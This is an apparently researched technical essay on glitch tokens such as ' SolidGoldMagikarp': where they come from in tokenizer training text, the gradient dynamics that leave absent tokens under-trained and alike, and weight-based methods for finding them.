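Rumbelow and Watkins traced " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " RandomRedditorWithNo", " Smartstocks", " Adinida" and " davidjl" to users of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members take turns posting the next whole number. The token " davidjl" comes from the username davidjl123. GPT-2's tokenizer separates letters from digits before it merges anything, so the token could not include the number. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, notes that davidjl123 ranked first on the forum, with 163,477 posts.

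It is well documented that these accounts exist and belong to the forum's most active members, but less clear how their names got into the tokenizer's training text. WebText was made from pages that Reddit users linked to, so posting on Reddit 163,477 times would not by itself put a name in it. Rumbelow and Watkins point to the forum's "Hall of Counters", a chart of the top contributors. A commenter found many of the names together in a file on the code-sharing site GitHub. Either page could be the source, or the training text may have included Reddit threads directly.

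It's also unclear how often the names appeared in GPT-2's training data. Another commenter reported that neither " TheNitrome" nor " TheNitromeFan" occurs in OpenWebText, as one would expect if the strings had disappeared between the two stages. But OpenWebText is a recreation of OpenAI's dataset and may lack pages that OpenAI had. Lao Mein found that GPT-2 continues these usernames as if they came from a Reddit discussion, which suggests that its training data included them in context. His main evidence is that GPT-2 puts a blank line after the name, but blank lines are common in all kinds of web text.

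GPT-4's vocabulary still contains " davidjl", but Willison reports that the model reads it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". He presumes that the entry goes back to GPT-2. If OpenAI built the new vocabulary from scratch, the name must also have been frequent in the text used to build it.

Two other usernames, " gmaxwell" and " petertodd", have no connection with counting. Greg Maxwell suggested an explanation in a comment. Many comments on Reddit had harassed him and Peter Todd, and he thought these had made the names common before Reddit or OpenAI removed the material. The commenter who doubted that a separate tokenizer text existed objected that ChatGPT could describe both men. This isn't a strong objection, because "Gregory Maxwell" and " gmaxwell" reach the model as different tokens. He made a better point that many websites mention " gmaxwell", and OpenAI would have had to remove those too.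 Nobody has produced direct evidence for either side.

### Lao Mein's search of OpenWebText

Lao Mein's *Glitch Token Catalog* (2024) describes the most thorough search for the origins of GPT-2's glitch tokens. He ran GPT-2's tokenizer over all 20,610 files of OpenWebText, each of which holds many web pages, and recorded which tokens occurred in each file. He then looked up the rare tokens in context. When a string did not occur in any file, he searched the web or looked at how GPT-2 continued it.

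| Token | Files containing it | Source he identified |
|---|---|---|
| "EStreamFrame" | 0 | Python code for the game service Steam |
| "EngineDebug" | 3 | error logs of a video game |
| "catentry" | 4 | code for managing a shop's stock |
| "UCHIJ" | 5 | Minecraft crash logs |
| "@#&" | 25 | code for a Minecraft add-on, and censored swearing |

He says he found a source for every token that Rumbelow and Watkins had left unexplained, except "?????-" and "?????-?????-". He also reports that most of the rare tokens he tried behave like glitch tokens, and that most known glitch tokens are rare in OpenWebText. He doesn't say how many tokens he tried or what share failed.

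The strange token "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" is a variable name from online shop code. Rumbelow and Watkins found it in the page source of an online shop, among the attributes of a dress, alongside other tokens such as "inventoryQuantity" and "quickShipAvailable". Nobody has shown which shop's pages were in the tokenizer's text. However, a shop generates its product pages from a template, so a variable name can appear a huge number of times on those pages and nowhere else.

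BPE built "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" in steps, and "oreAnd", "oreAndOnline" and "InstoreAndOnline" are also tokens. Lao Mein infers from their numbers that the last two almost never occurred outside the full name, but that "oreAnd" sometimes did. He found "oreAnd" in programming commands such as "IgnoreAndReturn". Even in training data made up only of these shop pages, the token "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" would therefore be very common and "oreAndOnline" almost absent.

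Video games produced another large group. Rumbelow and Watkins attributed ten tokens to Kerbal Space Program, a game about building spacecraft. They found "srfN", "istg" and "sqor" in a saved game on GitHub, which a player had uploaded to demonstrate a bug. A saved game repeats the same variables for each part of each spacecraft, so a single file can contain them hundreds of times. Minecraft logs are also repetitive. In OpenWebText, "UCHIJ" occurs 880 times, but only in five files and always as part of "UCHIJAAAA".

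A token that occurs 880 times in the data gets some training, but if it occurs only in crash logs, always in the same position, the model learns very little about how it might be used in a sentence. Lao Mein bases a different explanation for glitches on this. He argues that a token's frequency matters less than whether it helps to predict the text around it, and that models learn to ignore tokens that don't help.

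Lao Mein's best example is an encoding error that fills pages with "Ã" and "Â". GPT-2 has separate tokens for runs of these characters, each twice as long as the one before, because BPE kept joining pairs of equal runs. The 64-character token occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, always on archive.org pages. When he put such a run in the middle of a sentence about Paris, GPT-2 mostly continued the sentence as if the run weren't there.

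This is a reasonable account of what happens when a glitch token appears in ordinary text, though it rests on a few sample completions. It fits " SolidGoldMagikarp" less well, because ignoring the token wouldn't lead a model to answer "distribute". Lao Mein replies that a question about a token directs the model's attention to it, so the model has to use a vector it would normally ignore. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why the vector resembles one word rather than another.

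The most common token on his list is ".[", which occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files. He found it mostly in reference marks in text from Wikipedia, which OpenAI had removed from WebText. OpenWebText may therefore contain more of these marks than GPT-2's real training text did. The token's number is low (3,693), so the pair was very frequent in the tokenizer's text. If that text included Wikipedia, ".[" would be a large-scale case of the mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the training text. But other websites use the same notation, so this is only a possibility.

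### Fragments of common words

The token " practition" needs no shop or game to explain it. Rumbelow and Watkins had thought that its origin would probably remain a mystery, which Lao Mein took as a personal challenge. He noticed that " practitioner" and " practitioners" had entries of their own, and other users pointed out that BPE must have built " practition" on the way to them. His counts from OpenWebText show the same pattern in other words:

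| Fragment | Files containing it | Longer token | Files containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 13 | " practitioners" | 14,646 |
| "ortunately" | 14 | "Fortunately" | 15,667 |
| " volunte" | 34 | " volunteers" | 20,284 |
| " behavi" | 65 | " behaviour" | 20,497 |

The string " practition" appears in most of the files, but the token appears in only 13. In those 13, it comes mainly from misspellings, unusual forms such as "practitioning", and words broken across lines. For example, the tokenizer splits " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err", not " practitioner" and "r", because it applies its merges in the order it learned them. The merge for "err" is number 8,056 and the one for " practitioner" is number 32,110, so the "er" required for " practitioner" is already part of "err". This split puzzled Lao Mein, who expected the tokenizer to use the longer piece.

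Lao Mein reports that " practition" and "ortunately" behave as glitch tokens in GPT-2, while " volunte" and " behavi" mostly don't. This suggests a threshold of around 15 files, but the estimate is very rough because it is based on only four tokens.

He also proposed a way to find such fragments without any training data. If a fragment occurs only inside one longer token, the two should have almost the same token number, as " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" do. This works for usernames but not for his own main example. The numbers for " practition" and " practitioners" are 6,439 apart because the fragment's occurrences were divided between the singular and the plural. Each longer token was less frequent than the fragment, but together they accounted for nearly all of its occurrences.

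A model trained on exactly the text used to build its tokenizer would still have such fragments. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) call them "intermediate merge residues" and note that they waste vocabulary space and make models more vulnerable to unusual inputs.

### Single documents in StarCoder2's vocabulary

For GPT-2, the claim that one repetitive source can create a vocabulary entry is an inference. For StarCoder2 it is documented, because the developers of this family of programming models published the text from which they built the tokenizer. *Fishing for Magikarp* traced several under-trained tokens to single documents in it:

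- Some very long tokens come from a document that shows how long a variable name can be in the programming language Java. It repeats a misspelled version of the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet", beginning "Loremipumdolorsitamet", without any spaces.
- "BjKPZFq" comes from a document with data encoded as strings of letters and digits.
- "Ostschwizertütsch", which refers to a Swiss German dialect, comes from a file of solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect.

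One of the long tokens begins with "ittr", the end of one copy of the placeholder text, and continues into the next copy, so it must have come from text where the copies follow each other directly. BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents contain it, so a pair repeated often enough in one document can rank above pairs that appear in thousands of documents.

Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, reconstructed how BPE assembled one of these tokens, number 48,263 of 49,152. Many of its component pieces are also in the vocabulary and also look under-trained, so a single document can waste several related entries. The spelling mistake makes the under-training worse, since a project that used the correct placeholder text would not produce "ipum".

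They also examined the 2% of tokens that seem least trained in each of three programming models' vocabularies, based on measurements of the models' vectors. In StarCoder2, 44% of these tokens were variable or function names or parts of them. In CodeGemma and Qwen2.5-Coder, which have much larger multilingual vocabularies, such names made up about 1% or less, and most of the tokens were words or characters in non-Latin scripts. Repetitive code is thus a major source of under-trained tokens in some vocabularies but not all.

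StarCoder2 proves that a single document can put a token in the vocabulary. We can only infer from the model's vectors and behaviour that the token then rarely appeared in its training data. Chizhov and colleagues came closer to showing both in an experiment. They collected 14.4 million code files, built a BPE tokenizer from a random 0.25% of them, and trained a 100-million-parameter model on the full collection. For each merge, they counted the software projects that contained it.

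The first 5,000 merges included tokens that came from single projects, such as "PHPFHIR" and "HPFHIRConstants" from FHIR and "chordie" from guitartools. Sampling helps explain this, because a file in the 0.25% sample has about 400 times the weight there that it has in the full collection. A name repeated in that file can therefore be common in the tokenizer's training data but rare in the model's, even without deliberate filtering.

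Merges found in very few projects mostly produced tokens that looked under-trained. Tokens such as "perty", "verride" and "urrent" also looked under-trained, although they occurred in many projects. These are fragments of words ("property", "override" and "current"), like " practition". The experiment therefore separates two origins that are mixed together in GPT-2's list: strings that occur in hardly any documents and fragments of common words.

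### Models that share a vocabulary

Models with the same vocabulary have the same odd strings and leftover fragments, so any difference in how many of those tokens are under-trained must come from how developers trained the models. *Fishing for Magikarp* makes this comparison possible for two vocabularies. For each model, it tested the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious and counted a token as confirmed as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% even when prompted to repeat it.

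| Vocabulary | Model | Training text | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | same as the tokenizer's | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | same as the tokenizer's | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | different | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | WebText | 49 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | WebText | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | different | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | different | 200 of 999 |

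In both groups, the models trained on text less like the tokenizer's have more under-trained tokens. The research group EleutherAI trained GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the same text, the Pile. GPT-NeoX and Pythia, whose vocabulary was also built from the Pile, have 10 or 14 under-trained tokens, while GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary, has 200. GPT-NeoX's vocabulary can also have problems when a model is trained on other text, as OLMo shows. The number of under-trained tokens therefore depends on how well the vocabulary matches the training text.

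The confirmed tokens support this reading. Examples from GPT-NeoX and Pythia are "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which are fragments of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". When the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text, most of the remaining glitch tokens seem to be leftover fragments like these. OLMo's list includes the same fragments, but also many tokens made of punctuation and "medscimonit", which apparently comes from the web address of a medical journal.

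The other group shows a similar contrast. *Fishing for Magikarp* confirms " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The usernames it mentions for GPT-2, " TheNitrome" and " RandomRedditor", are both fragments of longer tokens. This pattern would be expected if GPT-2 had seen the full usernames in training and the later models had not. In that case, " SolidGoldMagikarp" would have become a severe problem only when developers reused the vocabulary with other text, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. However, these are a few hand-picked examples, and GPT-2 did badly on many whole strings in Rumbelow and Watkins's repetition test.

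GPT-J and Phi-2 also differ from GPT-2 in having untied embeddings, which affect their rare tokens and changed how the study chose tokens to test. Models within the GPT-NeoX group differ in how they apply weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, it affected only the embeddings of tokens in the current batch of text, while in OLMo v1.7 it also affected those of absent tokens. OLMo could therefore gradually lose what it had learned about a token that appeared a few times in its training data, even if the token appeared no more often in Pythia's.

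Preprocessing also differed. Partly because of a change in a software library, more than 200 tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks became unreachable in OLMo's tokenizer, meaning that no input text produces them. Using the same vocabulary therefore does not guarantee the same tokenization. The study left unreachable tokens out of its tests, so the 178 does not include them.

Counts can also vary a lot between models from the same family. *Fishing for Magikarp* confirmed 3,161 tokens in Gemma 2B but 800 in Gemma 7B, and 306 in Command R but 75 in the larger Command R+. The models in each pair share a vocabulary and presumably had similar training text, so a fourfold difference can arise for other reasons. The threefold difference between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is therefore only moderate evidence for the mismatch account. Pythia and OLMo are similar in size, but their counts differ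 nearly thirteenfold, which is much harder to explain without a difference in training text. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, using the same tokenizer but different training text.

### What vocabularies reveal about the data

A model's vocabulary partly reveals the text used to build its tokenizer, which the developers may never have meant to disclose. GPT-4o's vocabulary includes " 天天中彩票APP" (roughly "win the lottery every day app"), which *Fishing for Magikarp* lists among several tokens apparently taken from Chinese advertisements. The phrase must have been very common in the tokenizer's training text, but the study found that the model handles these tokens badly. This suggests that OpenAI removed most of the spam after building the tokenizer.

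Tokens can also come from mistakes in processing the data. Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers often write a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n, and the developers' software may have deleted the backslash and kept the n. Gemma's vocabulary has German words spelled with "ſ", an old form of the letter s, which suggests that the data included old books. It also has the phrase "stock photos" in several languages.

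Tokens missing from the vocabulary are harder to interpret. GPT-2's tokenizer uses three tokens for the Chinese comma but has single tokens for two punctuation marks that are common in Japanese. Lao Mein concludes that OpenAI almost certainly excluded Chinese text from the tokenizer's data on purpose. But the data may have contained very little Chinese to begin with, since it was collected from links on Reddit, an English-language site.

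Under-trained tokens can indicate which model another one came from. The French company Mistral did not consistently disclose the tokenizers of its commercial models, but *Fishing for Magikarp* found that its "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Meta's Llama 2. This was consistent with a leaked early version of the model, which had already suggested that Mistral built it from Llama 2. Without the leak, the result would be weaker evidence, because another company could have used Llama 2's tokenizer for a new model.

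The most informative study of OpenAI's later vocabularies is Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. OpenAI says only that it trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and filtered the data for harmful content. Finke measured the length of each token's input embedding and found that about 936 of the 201,088 were far shorter than the rest. He concluded that these tokens had probably never occurred in training.

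According to Finke, this group consists of reserved special tokens and a few single bytes, and does not include the Chinese spam phrases. If short vectors do mark tokens that never occurred in training, then the spam phrases, including those the models could not translate, occurred at least occasionally in the training of gpt-oss and would be under-trained rather than untrained.

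## What training gradients do to a token that never appears

Finke took the short input vectors in gpt-oss as a sign that their tokens never occurred in training. This inference depends on how training changes a model. After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the prediction error would change if each number in the model were slightly larger. It then moves each number a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If a token never appears, these steps have very different effects on its input vector, which the model reads, and its output vector, which the model uses to score the token as a possible next token.

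### The vector that the model reads

A model looks up a token's input embedding only when the token is in the text. If the token is absent, changing its embedding would not change any prediction, so its gradient is exactly zero. Only weight decay can still alter the vector. In AdamW, the optimizer that many developers use, decay multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. After $T$ steps, the embedding of an absent token $t$ is

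$$e_t^{(T)} = (1-\eta\lambda)^T \, e_t^{(0)}$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step shortens the vector by 0.003%. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of its original length is left, and it still points in its random starting direction. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which also weakens the decay. If the rate falls steadily to zero over those steps, about 22% of the length remains. Without decay, or with a rule that skips absent tokens, as in GPT-NeoX and Pythia, the vector doesn't change at all. *Fishing for Magikarp* describes the same two outcomes for absent input embeddings, which either shrink or keep a low starting value.

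The effect of a shorter vector depends on the rest of the model. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position in the text, and a shrunken embedding contributes little to the sum. But models also apply layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. A commenter on *Mapping the semantic void* objected that the post had not accounted for this rescaling. In a model that adds nothing to the embedding, normalization would largely undo the shrinkage for the first layer, which would then receive a random vector of normal size.

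### The vector that scores the token

The output embedding of an absent token does get a gradient, at every position in the training text. If the correct next token is $y$, the loss at one position is

$$L = -\log p_y = -u_y \cdot h + \log \sum_j e^{u_j \cdot h}$$

Differentiating with respect to the output embedding $u_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \left(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]\right) h$$

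where the term $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 if token $i$ is the correct one and 0 otherwise. For the correct token the factor in brackets is negative, so the training step moves its vector towards the final state $h$. For every other token the factor is positive and the step moves the vector away from $h$. An absent token is never correct, so it only ever gets pushed away.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, whose output vectors all start at zero, so each token has a probability of 0.25. The training text has two positions. At one, the final state is (1, 0.2) and the next token is A. At the other, the final state is (1, −0.2) and the next token is B. C and D never occur.

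| Token | Gradient at the first position | Gradient at the second position | Sum | Vector after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.75 × (1, 0.2) | 0.25 × (1, −0.2) | (−0.5, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.2) |
| B | 0.25 × (1, 0.2) | −0.75 × (1, −0.2) | (−0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, −0.2) |
| C | 0.25 × (1, 0.2) | 0.25 × (1, −0.2) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| D | 0.25 × (1, 0.2) | 0.25 × (1, −0.2) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |

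The two contexts differ only in their second coordinate, and the vectors for A and B now differ there too. The pushes on C and D in that coordinate cancel, so both vectors move by the same amount, directly away from the mean final state, (1, 0). Biś and colleagues described this common drift in 2021.

The step reduces the probability of C and D from 25% each to about 13%, so the next push is about half as strong and moves them to (−0.77, 0). The push never stops, because no finite score gives a probability of zero.

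A single occurrence makes a big difference to a token's vector. If a model gives a token a probability of one in a million, the pushes over a million positions add up to roughly one average final state. If the token is then the correct answer once, its vector is pulled about as strongly towards the final state in that context. A token that occurs a few times can therefore end up with a vector that reflects where it was used, while the vectors of absent tokens reflect only the average of everything else.

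*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tested the push in experiments on degeneration, a problem in which a model's token vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions. The paper divides the gradient for rare tokens into parts, including a push away from contexts where the correct token is common and another away from contexts where it is rare. The researchers switched off different parts during training and found that dealing with the push from common-token contexts largely solved the problem. These tokens were rare rather than absent, but the experiment shows that the push in the four-token example also matters in real models.

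### Why absent tokens become alike

C and D ended up identical because they both started at zero. Real models start from random vectors, and adding the same push to two different vectors leaves them just as far apart. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved a condition under which the gap closes. For gradient descent with weight decay, one training step changes the distance between the output vectors of two absent tokens $i$ and $j$ as follows:

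$$\left\|u_j' - u_i'\right\| \le \left(1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p\right)\left\|u_j - u_i\right\|$$

Here $r$ is the greatest length the final state can have, and $p$ is the highest probability the model gives to either token anywhere in the training data. The distance shrinks whenever $r^2 p < \lambda$, which happens once the model has learned to give absent tokens a probability close to zero.

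This condition is hard to meet. The models in their main experiments had final states of 1,024 numbers, and layer normalization gives such a state a squared length of about 1,024. With a decay of 0.001, $p$ would have to be below about one in a million.

The lemma is probably more cautious than it needs to be, because it allows for the push driving the two tokens apart, whereas with small steps the push brings them closer together. If C scores higher than D at some position, C also has the higher probability and so gets the stronger push, which moves its score toward D's. The gap therefore closes somewhat even without decay, mostly early in training, while absent tokens still have noticeable probabilities.

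The lemma also doesn't cover AdamW, so Lazić and colleagues tested that case by training small models with 100 tokens held out. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The held-out tokens were much more similar to each other than the trained tokens were, especially in models with layer normalization before the output. This was true even with weight decay set to zero.

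Adding the same large shift to two vectors can raise their cosine similarity without reducing the difference between them. AdamW makes a large shift likely because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a weak but steady gradient moves a vector almost as fast as a strong one. However, the held-out vectors had become very close in length as well as similar in direction.

### When one vector does both jobs

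In a model with tied embeddings, each token has a single vector that receives gradients from its use as both input and output. Training adjusts an ordinary token's vector for both uses. A token that never appears in the training data gets no input gradient, so the output gradient and weight decay alone determine its vector. If a user puts that token in a prompt, the model receives a vector that training has shaped only to make the token less likely as output, and that closely resembles the vectors of other absent tokens.

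With untied embeddings, the input vectors of absent tokens still have separate random directions, but the later layers never learn to use them. An untied model should therefore be more likely to treat each absent token as something arbitrary, while a tied model should tend to confuse absent tokens with one another.

Absent tokens are hard to output in both designs. In the four-token example, a typical final state such as (1, 0) gives C and D a score of −0.5, well below A and B. An unusual state such as (−1, 0) would favour C and D, which may be why Watkins could get GPT-3 to output every glitch token with enough changes to the prompt. But that state gives C and D the same score, and to repeat a particular absent token, the model also has to score it higher than the other absent tokens.

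### Distances from the centroid in three models

Rumbelow and Watkins published the distances between token embeddings and the centroid, the average of all embeddings. These distances are a partial test of the account.

| Model | Embeddings | Mean distance of all tokens | Typical distance of the anomalous tokens in the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | tied | 3.39 | 1.53 (among the closest) |
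| GPT2-xl | tied | 1.84 | 3.32 (among the farthest) |
| GPT-J | untied | 1.00 | 0.06 (among the closest) |

" TheNitrome" and several control characters, which almost never occur in web text, are among the closest tokens in GPT2-small and among the farthest in GPT2-xl. The account has to explain why these tokens are at opposite extremes in the two models.

Plain gradient descent on the output vectors moves absent tokens away from the centroid, which matches the result for GPT2-xl. At each position the probabilities add up to 1 and there is one correct token, so the gradients of all the output vectors add up to zero and the centroid doesn't move. In the example, the four vectors still sum to (0, 0) after the step. GPT2-small also ties its embeddings but shows the reverse of the GPT2-xl result.

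The prediction is only approximate for real models. AdamW and similar optimizers rescale each gradient separately, so the steps no longer cancel, and in a tied model the reading gradients of trained tokens can also move the centroid. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that anomalous tokens may stay close to their starting values and that the models may have started differently. They proposed looking at checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, which would show whether the tokens moved. The models may also have differed in decay or length of training.

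Distance from the centroid is also a crude measure, since two tokens on opposite sides of it can be equally far away. Projecting the vectors onto the mean final state would test the account more directly, because the account predicts which direction absent tokens move.

A strange-looking token isn't always near the other anomalous tokens. "quickShip" and "inventoryQuantity" both come from online shop code, but in GPT2-small "quickShip" lies 1.53 from the centroid, while "inventoryQuantity" is among the farthest tokens, at 5.23. So are "theless", "lihood" and "enegger", which almost always follow the same beginnings. Perhaps a token gets a very large vector when it is nearly certain in a few contexts and nearly impossible elsewhere. If so, "inventoryQuantity" would have appeared in GPT-2's training data, but only in one rigid template.

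### The common vector in GPT-J

GPT-J should be the simplest case, because its input embeddings are separate from its output embeddings. The input vector of a token that never appears should either be random or have shrunk towards zero. But *Mapping the semantic void* reports that the centroid of GPT-J's token embeddings is 1.718 from zero, and that every token's vector has a length between 1.74 and 2.24. GPT-J's glitch tokens are therefore all near the centroid rather than near zero.

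A commenter on *Mapping the semantic void* found the length of the mean embedding unexpected. If 50,257 vectors of length 2 pointed in unrelated directions, their average would have a length of only about 0.009, so GPT-J's vectors must have a large part in common. The numbers fit a picture in which each ordinary embedding is the sum of a common vector of length 1.72 and a perpendicular individual part of length about 1, since $1.72^2 + 1^2$ is close to $2^2$. The glitch tokens have the common part and almost no individual part.

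The gradient account explains why an absent token's individual part is so small, because nothing would have trained it and decay could have shrunk it. It doesn't explain how the token got the common part. The published distances fit two possible explanations. The model may learn a single vector and add it to every token's embedding, in which case training on any text would change it for all tokens. Or all the embeddings may have started from a common value other than zero.

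In this picture, two ordinary tokens with unrelated individual parts are about 1.41 apart, but an ordinary token and a glitch token are about 1.00 apart. A glitch token is therefore closer to most tokens than they are to each other. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's work identified this as hubness, a known effect in which a few points in high-dimensional data are among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

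### Models with tokens known to be absent

Lazić and colleagues controlled both the vocabulary and the training text of their small models, so these models, unlike GPT-3, can show what happens when a token is completely absent from training. The models had 60 to 75 million parameters and learned to solve logic puzzles, such as deciding whether B is true given "A" and "If A then B", by writing out each deduction before answering. Every symbol was a single token, and the 100 held-out tokens appeared only in the tests.

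The standard model solved puzzles with familiar symbols but failed when the symbol in the question was a held-out token. It often left the token out of its reasoning or wrote a familiar symbol in its place. In one example, the rule was that "enchanting" implies the held-out token, but the model copied it with "perfect" as the conclusion. This resembles ChatGPT's answer "distribute", though here the token was certainly absent from training.

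Lazić and colleagues then added a component that copies tokens from the input. With enough variety in the training symbols, the model could handle one held-out token. It still failed when all the symbols in a puzzle were held-out tokens, which is consistent with it being able to write them but not tell them apart. The researchers froze all the embeddings at their random starting values, which kept them from becoming alike, and the models learned to handle even these puzzles.

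This is good evidence that the similarity of the vectors causes part of the failure. But freezing only the symbols' vectors worked less well than freezing all the vectors, which Lazić and colleagues did not expect and could not explain. Freezing also has other effects, and it made the models' predictions considerably worse in a separate test on ordinary web text.

Google's Gemma 3 models provide a similar test at a larger scale. They use tied embeddings, and Google left 99 of the 262,144 tokens in their vocabulary unused so that other developers could give them a purpose. Lazić and colleagues compared these 99 tokens with 100 randomly chosen ones in the instruction-tuned models.

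| Gemma 3 model | Numbers per embedding | Mean cosine similarity, unused tokens | Mean cosine similarity, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,152 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 3,840 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 5,376 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The collapse is severe only in the smallest model. Similarity in the larger models is still far above chance, since two random vectors of 5,376 numbers rarely have a cosine similarity more than 0.03 from zero. But at 0.24, most of each vector still differs from the others, so a large model would be much better able to distinguish unused tokens than the 1B model. The models differ in more than embedding size, so the comparison can't show why the collapse is weaker in larger models.

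Similar drift may happen after the main training. In Gemma 3 1B, some pairs of tokens, often HTML tags and symbols from non-Latin scripts, became more alike during instruction tuning. Lazić and colleagues suggest that the tuning data contained few or none of these, though they could not check, and they doubt that the change does much harm. The unused tokens instead became slightly less alike. Their mean similarity in the 4B model fell from 0.43 before instruction tuning to 0.33 after it.

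They also tested whether the unused tokens are harder to learn. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on logic puzzles in which the 80 symbols were unused tokens, English adjectives or letters. The model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps to reach the same accuracy with unused tokens.

Lazić and colleagues say only that this may result from the collapse. The model had already been trained to read and write the adjectives and letters, so they would have had an advantage even if the unused tokens' vectors had been completely distinct. Testing a fourth set, made of unused tokens with new random vectors, would separate the two effects. The test also used the model with by far the worst collapse.

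### Vectors that belong to no token

If glitch tokens are just vectors that the model never learned to handle, then any random vector should have a similar effect. *Nokens* (Hoagy, 2023) proposes testing this by making up vectors, called nokens, and feeding them to the first layer as though they were token embeddings. A vocabulary contains a limited number of glitch tokens, but researchers can make as many nokens as they need and compare different kinds, such as vectors drawn from the initial random distribution or slightly altered embeddings of real tokens.

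Hoagy was most interested in whether nokens could make a chat model behave in ways its developers had tried to train out, as " petertodd" seemed to. If so, developers might use nokens to find and remove that behaviour. He also cautioned that failures on nokens might have nothing to do with failures on real text, and that the space of possible vectors might be too large for training to cover. The problem isn't entirely artificial, though, since a model that accepts images may receive vectors that don't match any entry in its vocabulary.

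Watkins ran a version of the experiment on GPT-J, asking for a typical definition of a random vector placed between quotation marks. In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, he extended it to sixteen models without instruction tuning, including GPT-2, Pythia and Mistral 7B, using 50 vectors at each of many distances from the centroid. The most common theme in the definitions was belonging or not belonging to a group. Many of the models produced definitions such as "a person who is not a member of the clergy".

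Watkins offered no explanation, but one of his controls suggests that models give these definitions when they are asked for a definition and have nothing to define. He asked the models to define an empty pair of quotation marks, with no artificial vector in the prompt, and got many of the same answers. GPT2-xl and OpenLLaMA 7B v2 mentioned people who are not members of the clergy, and two Pythia models mentioned people outside the Mormon church. According to a comment on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, the model starts with a common form of definition, has no information about the word when it needs to be specific, and fills the gap with a common phrase.

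At least one glitch token got the same kind of answer. When Watkins asked the base version of GPT-3 to define a long run of "Ã" and "Â" characters, it described a member of the Mormon church. This supports the guess that GPT-3's "I can't hear you" was a response to something like an empty prompt, although Watkins tested definitions rather than requests to repeat a string.

He concluded from the empty-string results that layer normalization plays no central role. The results show only that the answers can occur without unusual vectors. Normalization could still help to explain why a vector thousands of times farther out than any real token gets the same vague definition as one at the centroid.

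### Why one word and not another

The gradient account predicts that a model will have trouble identifying an absent token and will rarely write it, but not what the model will write instead. If all absent tokens had identical vectors, the model would give the same answer for each. But ChatGPT consistently answered "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan", so it must have had some way to distinguish them.

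The difference could come from a few occurrences in training or from the random vectors that the tokens started with. A random vector is still fixed, so the model processes it the same way each time. If it happens to resemble the embedding of "distribute" in some respect that later layers use, the model will keep answering "distribute" without having learned a connection.

A specific answer doesn't prove that a model learned something about a token. When Watkins had GPT-J define artificial vectors, its definitions became more specific at the distance from the centroid where most real tokens lie, along the lines of "a small furry animal found in South America". No training text had linked those vectors with animals. The argument that the model learned something is stronger for " gmaxwell", where the answers matched facts about the real person.

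Training the same model twice on the same text with different random starting values would help decide between these explanations. If the association between " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "distribute" came from the data, it should tend to reappear, and if it came from the starting vector, the second model should give some other word. The same comparison would be useful for the insults, since the account doesn't explain why "StreamerBot" should lead to "You're a jerk". The wording presumably depends on the prompt and on what GPT-3 had learned about how people reply to each other.

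## Finding under-trained tokens from weights, outputs and gradients

If a token never appears in the training text, training changes its vectors differently from those of other tokens, so anyone with the model's weights can look for such tokens without seeing the text. *Fishing for Magikarp*, by Sander Land and Max Bartolo, turned this into a practical method that uses the weights to pick out suspicious tokens, then prompts the model to check them.

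### Ranking by weights, then prompting

The method has four steps:

1. Turn every token into text and tokenize the text again. Set aside tokens that hold only part of a character, and unreachable tokens, which come back with a different number.
2. Score the remaining tokens. If the embeddings are untied, the score is the length of the token's input embedding. If they are tied, it is the cosine distance between the token's vector and the average vector of some tokens known to be unused.
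3. Take the 2% of tokens with the lowest scores and prompt the model to write each one.
4. Confirm a token as under-trained if its probability never reaches 1%.

For a tied model, let $R$ be the set of unused tokens and $u_i$ the vector of token $i$. The score is

$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} u_j, \qquad d_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

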